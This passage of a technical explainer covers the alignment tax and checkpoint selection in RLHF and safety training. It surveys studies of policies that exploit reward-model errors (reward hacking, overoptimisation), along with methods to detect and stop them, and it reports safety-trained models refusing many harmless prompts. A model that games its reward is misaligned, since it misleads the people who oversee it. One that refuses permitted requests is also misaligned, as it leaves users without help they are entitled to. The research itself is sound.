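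When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO, its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. They reduced these losses by mixing in updates on the kind of text used for pretraining. The combined objective was

average reward − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text,

where γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. The last term gives the policy a reason to keep predicting ordinary text well while it learns to earn reward. They called this version PPO-ptx.

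The mixture removed much of the loss without making labellers like the responses less. The score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, rose above GPT-3's. With longer training, however, two reading-comprehension scores ended slightly below GPT-3's. A larger KL penalty worked less well than the mixture, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to responses to the training prompts, so it does little to protect abilities directly when those prompts don't use them.

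### Averaging weights before and after training

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax throughout the training of OpenLLaMA-3B. In each round, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, a reward model selected the best, and the model trained on that response. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Testing only at the end of training would have missed the early improvement.

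They compared several ways to reduce the tax, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters. All of these reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off usually came from averaging the models before and after alignment training:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after.

If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.60 afterwards, an α of 0.2 gives 0.52. This requires no further training, so developers can make and test a range of models from one pair.

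Averaging also did better than replaying pretraining data on two of three groups of tests, even when the replayed data was four times as large as the alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay did worse because their sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The effect of averaging depended on which part of the network was averaged. In some experiments, averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the scores on the language tests. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version that uses a different α for each part of the network, with the overall average fixed. They recommended an average α of 0.2, which in their formula gives most of the weight to the model before alignment.

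They then applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.1% to 9.3%. With 805 prompts, the margin of error for a win rate at this level is about 2 points, so the 1.2-point gain is weak evidence of better answers. These comparisons start from the aligned model, so they show how much averaging recovered but not how much of the original tax remained. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the tax.

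### Safety training for reasoning models

Huang and colleagues found much larger losses when they trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from either SafeChain or DirectRefusal. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before a refusal, while DirectRefusal examples all contain the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

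The tests covered competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). A separate model judged how often the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts were harmful:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
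| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored below the original chat model on every reasoning test. The accuracy figures don't separate refusals, shortened reasoning and wrong answers. Since every DirectRefusal example taught the model to stop reasoning after one sentence, some of the drop may come from shorter reasoning rather than lost knowledge.

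SafeChain's tax is smaller and less certain. Almost half of its 7.1-point average comes from a 10-point drop on AIME24, which has only 30 questions, so that drop is a difference of three answers.

In two other reasoning models, a larger alignment tax did not bring a larger gain in safety. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA, but its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because another DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled its own outputs.

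They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning could give different results. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews later remedies, including new safety datasets and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites work in which shorter reasoning examples gave a better trade-off, so the length of DirectRefusal's examples alone can't explain its large tax.

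### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Two methods from 2026 try to prevent the alignment tax during training. Both start from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most strongly affects a loss function. A safety update may damage reasoning if it also moves the weights in a direction that matters for reasoning.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, calculate gradients on small sets of general tasks and remove the part of each safety gradient that lies along them. If a model had only two weights, with a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a general-task direction of (1, 0), they would use (0, 4). To a first approximation, this leaves performance on the general tasks unchanged. They recalculate the general-task directions regularly because these change as the weights change.

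They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO:

| Test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
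| HHH (choosing helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AdvGLUE (deliberately altered language tasks) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

Across these six tests, the average tax fell from 5.1 points to 1.9. The method recovered almost all of the loss on IFEval and about half of the loss on AdvGLUE, but it increased the loss on MMLU. The safety scores stayed close to those from ordinary training.

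The result for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct was less clear. Ordinary training lowered IFEval from 67.3 to 43.3, and projection brought it back to 57.7. But the score on WildChat, one of the safety tests, was 45.8 with projection and 59.4 without, so some of the recovery may have come from weaker safety training. Projection also adds to the alignment tax in the wider sense by slowing training, which took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes in a comparison using supervised fine-tuning.

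Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the tax relative to a pretrained model, but these experiments start from models that have already had instruction training. The figures measure only the tax of the additional safety training.

### A small average tax with a larger loss inside it

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with separate rewards for different aspects of safety, and trains on reasoning problems at the same time. It compares the safety gradient with the reasoning gradient and changes the safety gradient only when the two conflict. For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0), a safety gradient of (3, 4) stays the same because it also helps reasoning, but (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

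They report average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge for three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model size | Before | After SAVeR² | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 47.4 | −1.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 73.4 | 73.8 | −0.5 |

These averages suggest a small or negative tax, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. If the test had 166 problems, which would fit these percentages, the model solved ten fewer. The drop could be partly chance, but the loss may be larger than the average suggests. Projection did little to prevent the drop, since the score without projection was 32.5%.

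The training on reasoning problems complicates the comparison, because practice on mathematics and code can raise scores in those subjects while safety training lowers them, and the two effects can cancel out. To isolate the safety tax, the developer would need to compare the model with one that had the same reasoning practice but no safety training.

Refusing harmless requests is another part of the alignment tax that the average leaves out. The starting model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, while a version trained with SAVeR² refused 47.7%. That version appears to be the 7-billion-parameter model in the main results, because it has the same safety scores. Adding harmless prompts to training reduced refusals to 22.3%, still almost five times the starting model's rate.

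Sun, Liu and colleagues also count a negative tax as zero. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure only harm, but it makes noisy results look worse on average. Suppose training has no effect and the measured change has a standard deviation of 2 points. Gains and losses average out to zero, but replacing every gain with zero produces an average tax of 0.8 points. Reporting the signed difference avoids this problem.

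### Is some tax unavoidable?

The evidence doesn't support the general claim that a safety tax is inevitable, because the result varies with the model, the data and the test. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make that claim in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off they observed seemed unavoidable.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to two models at varying strengths, and the size of the alignment tax differed between them. The strongest setting lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 57.0% to 54.7%, while its MMLU score rose slightly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K score fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

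Tice and colleagues tried to improve alignment before the usual alignment training. They added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. In one set of test scenarios, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After all the models had the same later training, those with the added documents averaged 2 to 4 points lower on seven capability tests, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal tax.

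The version that used the documents throughout pretraining lost more on some tests than it did on average. It scored 74% on ARC Easy, a science test, compared with 85% for the ordinary model, and 55% instead of 66% on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge. PIQA offers two choices, so guessing gives 50%, and the model's advantage over guessing fell from 16 points to 5. A version that used the documents only in about the last tenth of pretraining scored 83% on ARC Easy but still only 58% on PIQA. Another, which used them only in a short extra stage at the end, largely avoided both losses, scoring 83% and 63%. Both of these versions scored 6 points lower than the ordinary model on MMLU. Each version came from a single pretraining run, so some of these differences may be chance.

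*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the tax is an artefact of how people measure it. In several model families, some benchmark scores fall as others rise, but dividing all the scores by the width of the model makes them rise and fall together. This comparison is between models of different sizes, not between one model before and after alignment. Dividing by width can also create the agreement by itself. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on one test and 60, 50 and 40 on another. Dividing by widths of 1, 2 and 4 gives 40, 25 and 15 on the first test and 60, 25 and 10 on the second. Both sets of scores now fall as width increases, although the wider models are still better at the first test and worse at the second.

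There is a simpler argument that a tax on a particular test is avoidable. A developer could keep the original model for mathematics questions and use the aligned model for everything else. If the system sends every mathematics question to the original model, its mathematics score will be the same as that model's. The combined system would be more complicated and need more memory, which is a tax only in the wider sense.

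Some losses are the purpose of the training. If a test rewards a model for giving instructions that the developer wants it to refuse, successful training must lower the score. On other tests, the evidence shows that alignment can leave particular scores unchanged or improve them. Test scores can't show that a model has lost nothing, because no set of tests covers everything a model can do.

### Plotting gains against losses

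A developer can see the trade-off by plotting each checkpoint's alignment gain on the horizontal axis and its change on a capability test on the vertical axis. Each test gets its own line, which joins the checkpoints in training order. These invented results show how to read the plot:

| Step | Gold win rate | Mathematics | Translation | Average of the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
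| 200 | 58 | 73 | 58 | 65.5 |
| 400 | 62 | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| 600 | 61 | 74 | 50 | 62 |

In the first 200 steps, the policy gains 8 points in win rate and loses 2 in translation. In the next 200, it gains only 4 more points in win rate and loses another 3 in translation. Step 600 is worse than step 400 on every measure, so a developer can exclude it. A developer who has set a minimum translation score can also exclude any checkpoint below that score.

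The horizontal axis should show a gold score, not the training reward. The gold win rate shows that the translation ability lost after step 400 brought no further improvement in alignment. If the proxy reward kept rising after that step, a plot of it would suggest otherwise. Lin and colleagues' main plots use reward, which is one reason their later checks with a separate preference model and GPT-4 are useful.

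A developer can also use this plot to compare methods, for example by adding a line for averaged models with different values of α to see whether they lose less translation quality at the same win rate. Each point needs a margin of error, since small differences may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

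### What an average can hide

In the example above, the two-test average is the same at step 400 as at the start, even though the translation score has fallen by 5 points. More tests make this problem worse. With ten tests, a 20-point loss on one lowers the average by only 2 points, and gains of 2.3 points on each of the other nine would raise the average slightly overall.

Combining safety and capability in one score makes it even harder to see what has changed. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting them separately. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also warn against relying on their overall "average gain", which covers four safety tests and six others. In their figures, the average gain matches the mean percentage change across the ten tests, so a small change to a very low score can have a large effect on it.

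Ordinary safety training gave the Qwen model an average gain of 34.0%, even though its scores fell on all six general tests. Almost all of the gain came from WildChat, where the score rose 311%, from 16.0 to 65.8. Projection raised the average gain to 42.7%, but about 7.5 of the 8.8 extra percentage points came from SimpleQA, where the score rose only from 0.5 to 3.0. The much larger recovery on IFEval, from 51.9 to 64.0, contributed less than 2 percentage points.

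## Rules for choosing the checkpoint

To choose a checkpoint, a developer has to combine the gold scores and the capability scores in a rule. The usual choice is a version of early stopping, the old practice of ending training when a held-out score stops improving:

1. Before training, fix the gold judgement, the held-out prompts, a minimum score for each capability test, the interval between evaluations and the number of declines that will end the run.
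2. At each interval, save a checkpoint and measure its gold score and capability scores.
3. Discard the checkpoint if any capability score is below its minimum. Otherwise, keep it if its gold score is the highest so far among those that passed.
4. Stop training when the gold score has fallen the chosen number of times in a row, counting discarded checkpoints too.
5. Use the checkpoint that was kept. If none passed, use the starting model.

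These invented results show the rule at work. The developer accepts an alignment tax of at most 4 points on a mathematics test and stops after two declines in a row:

| Step | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold win rate | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.9 | 55% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 8 | 1.6 | 59% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 18 | 2.1 | 62% | 3.0 |
| 400 | 32 | 2.5 | 64% | 5.0 |
| 500 | 50 | 2.8 | 61% | 5.5 |
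| 600 | 72 | 3.0 | 57% | 7.0 |

Step 600 has the highest proxy reward, step 400 the highest win rate and step 100 the lowest alignment tax. Under the rule, training ends at step 600 and the developer keeps step 300, because step 400 exceeds the permitted tax. With a tax limit of 5 points, the developer would have kept step 400. The right limit depends on what the developer wants the model for, so it can't be determined by measurement. Setting the limit in advance at least stops the developer from choosing it to suit a favourite checkpoint.

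A developer could instead subtract a multiple of the tax from the win rate and keep the checkpoint with the highest result. With a multiple of 0.5, this rule picks step 400, and with a multiple of 1, steps 300 and 400 tie at 59. But a high enough win rate can then make up for any loss of capability, even one that makes the model useless for some of its users.

### How many declines to wait for

One decline is weak evidence that quality is falling, because gold scores fluctuate even when quality doesn't change. Two declines in a row can also happen by chance. Suppose quality has levelled off and each score differs from it only by independent noise. Any three consecutive scores then have a one in six chance of being in descending order. The chance of two declines in a row at some point is about 52% over six evaluations and 77% over ten. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but a slow improvement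 hidden by noise would look much the same as a plateau.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-decline rule in a simulated computing cluster shared by several customers. When a job's evaluation score falls twice in a row, the scheduler ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and frees the processors for other work. In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs were RLHF runs. Quality in 60% of those runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, while in the others it kept rising. The scheduler had access to the scores but no information about which kind of run each job was.

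| Rule | Precision (share of stopped jobs that were in the declining group) | Recall (share of declining jobs stopped) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss was a poor guide because it levelled off at about the same point in both kinds of run.

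Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs that a rule stopped. They report a rate of 64.5% for a rule that stops every RLHF run, but by that definition the rate would be 100%. Their figures make sense if the calculation also counts jobs that used other training methods, which were never meant to decline. In that case, the two-decline rule stopped a little over 2% of the healthy RLHF runs, which is still low.

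The more serious limitation is that these curves are simulated. The researchers built the rise and fall into them and made the noise independent from one checkpoint to the next. They also assumed that DPO runs never decline, although Rafailov and colleagues found that they do. Zhang and colleagues say that the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs. Even in simulation, noisier scores weakened the rule. At a noise level of 0.05, which the researchers consider the upper end of the realistic range, precision fell to 91% and recall to 89%. At 0.12, they were 81% and 70%.

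The right number of declines to wait for depends on how often the developer evaluates. The simulated runs had an evaluation after every 15% of training, so a run that peaked late had only two or three evaluations left. Waiting for three declines stopped 57 runs instead of 93, and waiting for four stopped only two. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% at 15% intervals and less than 1% at 30% intervals. These figures include the processor time for evaluations but not the price of human raters, which could easily reverse the comparison.

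A rule that requires consecutive declines can fail to trigger when win rates fluctuate below their peak. Win rates of 64, 61, 62, 60 and 61, for example, never fall twice in a row, although the policy has gone four evaluations without beating its best score. A developer can avoid this by counting the evaluations since the best score instead.

### A fixed KL budget

A KL budget ends training when the policy reaches a chosen divergence from the starting model. In the invented run, a budget of 20 nats would stop training just after step 300, while a budget of 50 would stop it at step 500, where the win rate has dropped by 3 points. The rule needs no gold scores during the run, but choosing a good budget usually requires gold scores from an earlier one.

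There is some evidence that such a KL budget carries over to a larger policy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. A budget in training steps would have carried over less well, because the larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps. But this comparison used the same reward model and algorithm for both policies. A larger reward model changes the KL at which the gold score peaks, and the peak comes at a much higher KL with PPO than with best-of-n.

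Aouad and colleagues offer a theoretical guide to how the KL budget should change as the developer collects more comparisons. In their simplified model, the upper limit on the gold gain stops rising once KL reaches log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that a response suits a given prompt. A budget that follows this formula grows slowly, rising by about 2.3 nats when the number of comparisons increases tenfold and by about 0.7 when it doubles, however large the dataset already is.

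For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, this means n can grow in proportion to M. If p is 0.01, a developer with 300,000 comparisons could use a budget of 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 draws.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a guarantee in the other direction. For a suitable choice of comparisons, starting policy and proxy, the gain is at least a constant times

σ√(the smaller of K and log(p√(2M))),

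where K is the KL budget and σ the standard deviation of the gold scores. With the same p and M, this guaranteed gain stops rising at 2.0 nats, or about 20 draws. The two results therefore agree that the useful budget grows with log M, but they leave a range from 20 draws to 16,000. The developer would still have to find the actual number by measurement.

### A KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages divergence throughout training instead of ending the run at a set KL. Gao and colleagues compared PPO runs with different penalties, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. A heavier penalty only made the run settle at a lower KL, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early.

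At the same KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but the same gold scores. The resulting policies must therefore have been different. The proxy scores may have been higher because a run with a penalty takes more steps to reach the same KL, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its movement away from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

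If a penalty works like early stopping, its weight β has to be right before the run starts. Take the earlier reinforcement learning example, where the gold score is d × (0.6 − 0.2 × log d) and d is the square root of KL, and suppose that the proxy score equals d. Maximising d − β × d² gives d = 1/(2β):

| β | KL where the run settles | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 nats | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 100 nats | 1.39 |
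| 0.025 | 400 nats | 0.02 |

The best possible gold score is 1.48, at 55 nats. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes no difference to the gold score, but halving it again removes almost all of the gain. Each value of β also requires its own run, whereas saving checkpoints from a single run lets the developer compare many values of KL.

Later evidence bears on the comparison only indirectly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with judge models, a KL penalty didn't prevent the gold score from falling, as we would expect if the penalty only affects when a run stops. Kwa and colleagues' result is less favourable to penalties, because it shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can satisfy a KL penalty and earn a very high proxy reward with almost no gold gain.

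By contrast, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, write that a KL penalty can greatly reduce reward hacking but also blocks useful changes, because it acts on the probability of every token. If so, a penalty can lower the best gold score a run can reach, whereas early stopping does not. They make this point to motivate a different method, not as the result of a test like Gao and colleagues'. A direct test would be to train with several penalties under different PPO settings and compare the gold scores at equal KL.

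### Tuning best-of-n from one gold sample

Gold scores for every checkpoint may cost too much, especially if experts supply them. Best-of-n is easier to tune because the starting model doesn't change, so a single set of gold scores can serve for every value of n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* turns this into an algorithm called HedgeTune. The developer scores a sample of the starting model's responses with both the proxy and the gold judgement, and converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. HedgeTune then finds the value of n at which the average of

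gold score × (1/n + log u)

over the responses that best-of-n would choose is zero. This average is the rate at which the gold score changes as n grows, so it is zero at the peak.

The same method can tune soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). If two candidates have proxy scores of 2 and 1, the system picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when λ is 1 and half the time when λ is 0. With a very large λ, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. The gold score peaks where its covariance with the proxy percentile, among the chosen responses, falls to zero.

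*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also finds a trade-off in λ, through theoretical analysis. Ordinary best-of-n is preferable with a perfect reward model, but with an imperfect one, an intermediate λ is best for any given n. The argument concerns an upper bound on the gold score, so it doesn't identify the best λ.

HedgeTune found the peak in an experiment where the researchers had made the proxy wrong about its highest-scoring responses. With errors in the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave a gold score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 draws or more. Some of that advantage would disappear if the developer could use fewer draws. The researchers also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a larger reward model. For these proxies, they note that trial and error can find a good setting when gold scores aren't available for calibration.

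The sample has to be large enough to include the worthless responses that score highly. If only one response in 1,000 is like this, a sample of 500 will usually contain none, and HedgeTune won't limit n to avoid them. The method also doesn't extend to choosing checkpoints, because training changes the responses, and the gold scores for the starting model's responses don't apply to the new ones.

### Limits on the proxy and on its errors

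Constrained training builds a limit into the objective. Zhang and colleagues mention constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2024, as a way to prevent overoptimisation. One simple constraint would be a ceiling on the proxy reward. In the invented run above, the win rate peaks at a proxy reward of 2.5, so training could hold the reward there instead of raising it to 3.0. The developer would need gold scores from an earlier run to set the ceiling, and retraining the reward model could change the right value.

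With a strong enough assumption about the proxy's errors, a stopping rule needs no gold scores at all. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the gold score changes at a rate of Var(proxy) − Cov(gap, proxy), where the gap is the proxy score minus the gold score. Let s be the standard deviation of the proxy scores among the current policy's responses to a prompt, and suppose that the gap's standard deviation is at most g. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

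rate of change of gold ≥ s² − s × g = s × (s − g).

The gold score can't be falling while s, the standard deviation of the proxy scores, is greater than g, the size of the proxy's errors. If g is 1 and s is 1.5, more training is safe. As the policy concentrates on high-scoring responses, s shrinks, and the guarantee ends once s reaches 1. The rule is cautious, because the gold score may keep rising long after that point. Its weakness is that a developer who estimates g from gold scores on the starting model's responses may set it too low, because the errors may be much larger on the responses the policy writes later.

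### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Miao and colleagues look for overoptimisation inside the reward model. They train a reward model, InfoRM, to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping the information that predicts people's preferences and discarding as much of the rest as possible. In this compressed representation, responses that exploited the reward lay far from the starting model's responses, while normal responses from the trained policy lay close to them.

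The Mahalanobis distance measures the separation in standard deviations from the average and allows for correlations between the numbers. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a known distribution, so each new response gets a p-value. The signal is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01.

A response three standard deviations from the average has a p-value of 0.003 when the representation has one number, which makes it an outlier, but 0.011 when it has two, which doesn't. About 1% of the starting model's own responses should be outliers, so a share that climbs well above 1% during training is a warning.

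The method needs an InfoRM reward model and responses from the starting model, but no gold scores during training. Miao and colleagues checked the outlier pattern on four language models and 15 datasets, and propose using the signal for early stopping and hyperparameter tuning. They relied on GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward, so there is little evidence about exploits that GPT-4 would miss. Distance from the starting model is also only an indirect sign of a problem. Outliers might come from a policy that learned a better way to answer, and the signal might miss false claims that look ordinary.

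### The self-internalisation gap

For policies trained on rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it. The self-internalisation gap is

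average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

Suppose the averages are −1.10 without the rubric and −0.90 with it. The gap is −0.20 because the policy is less likely to write such responses without the rubric. If later training raises the average without the rubric to −0.95 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.05, and the policy now writes much as if it had been given the rubric. The idea is to stop training when the gap is closest to zero.

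The researchers tested this on medical and science prompts, with a weaker and a stronger training judge in each field. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the checkpoint that their panel of frontier models scored highest. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. A high correlation is easy to get when both curves rise almost to the end, as they did with the stronger judge. The runs with the weaker judge are more informative because the panel's score and the gap both peaked partway through, while the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

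Computing the signal takes far fewer resources than querying three frontier models about every criterion. But each configuration was trained only once, and all the policies came from the Qwen2.5 family.

The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the runs with the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. But when frontier models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting model in both fields, and the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons in science. A developer who uses the gap to choose a checkpoint therefore still needs an occasional gold judgement that doesn't depend on the rubric.

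### Stopping or retraining the reward model

Instead of stopping when the gold score peaks, a developer can collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. As noted earlier, the fitted formula from Gao and colleagues predicts that dividing a run of total distance d into k equal stages adds b × d × log k to the gold score. The extra term arises because each stage gains

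(d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)),

and log(d/k) is smaller than log d by log k.

With a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and d = 7.4, the peak for a single stage, the prediction is:

| Stages | Gold score | Gain from the last added stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | – |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.53 | 0.43 |

The returns diminish only because the total distance is fixed. If every stage instead went as far as its own peak, each would add another 1.48 to the gold score, which would rise without limit. That can't be right, which shows how heavily the result depends on assuming that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances can be added together.

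In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxies had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and the gold scores. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds, which is unusually thorough for this kind of work.

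Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round as the reward models improved. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every design. This is broadly consistent with diminishing returns, but it doesn't test the log k formula, which would require varying the number of stages while keeping the total distance and the amount of data fixed.

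Wolf and colleagues got much better results when they trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far than when they used only the latest comparisons or a sample of constant size. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having more labels, whereas the formula attributes it only to how recent the labels are.

Starting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Methods that started from the previous round's policy often failed to recover if that policy had already overoptimised. Retraining therefore doesn't remove the need to stop before overoptimisation. A developer who wants to build on an earlier round has good reason to start from the checkpoint with the highest gold reward rather than the last one.

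Retraining helps most when the gold score fell because the reward model was extrapolating. Gao and colleagues note that it does not change the loss caused by noise in the labels. It also would not help if the people or models providing the labels all miss the same fault, because the new comparisons would contain the same mistake.

### Whether reward model benchmarks predict the peak

Ideally, a benchmark would show, before any training, how far a developer can optimise against a reward model. Benchmarks such as RewardBench test whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such tests predict overoptimisation in mathematics, where correct answers can serve as the gold judgement.

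For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 draws and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold curves. Their measure of overoptimisation is

γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve.

A γ of zero means that the curves coincide. Reward models with a lower γ tended to produce better results under both best-of-n and PPO. Measuring γ directly takes more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it would save a lot of computation.

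The benchmark's design mattered a great deal. RewardBench's mathematics test pairs correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF training. Its results explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one of the two policies. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by recognising the style alone. The best design used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and counted a success only if the reward model scored every correct solution above every incorrect one. It explained 94% of the variation for that policy and 84% for the other, though this was probably partly luck, since it was the best of 16 designs tested on only 14 reward models.

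A benchmark chosen for its correlation with γ can still predict PPO results less well than another design. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ. It explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues take this as a case of Goodhart's law and advise against treating γ as a target.

Even a perfect prediction of γ wouldn't locate the gold peak. Suppose the proxy score equals d and the experiment runs to d = 2.4, close to the limit for 1,024 draws. A gold curve of d − 0.25d² peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws. A gold curve of 0.6d never peaks, yet both curves have a γ of 0.67. In the second case, the gap exists because the proxy overstates every gain by the same proportion, which does no harm to the choice of response.

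A well-designed benchmark can therefore help a developer choose between reward models, but the developer still needs gold scores from the run itself to decide where to stop. Kim and colleagues' curves also come only from best-of-n, so they provide no evidence about where the peak would fall under PPO.

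## Errors that come from the selection itself

Keeping the checkpoint with the highest gold score optimises against that score, even if the gold judgement had no influence on training. Each gold score depends partly on luck, because the sample of prompts may happen to suit one checkpoint better than another. The checkpoint with the highest score is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so on average its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

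### Ten equally good checkpoints

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and each faces the opponent on its own 500 prompts. Without ties, each score has a standard error of 2.24 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is too high by an average of

1.54 × 2.24 = 3.4 points.

The developer would typically report a win rate of about 53% for a model that is no better than its opponent. The lowest score is 3.4 points too low on average, so the highest and lowest of the ten scores differ by nearly 7 points. If the highest score comes from the middle of the run, chance alone can produce what looks like a peak and decline in the gold curve.

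| Checkpoints | Average overstatement with 500 comparisons each | With 2,000 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
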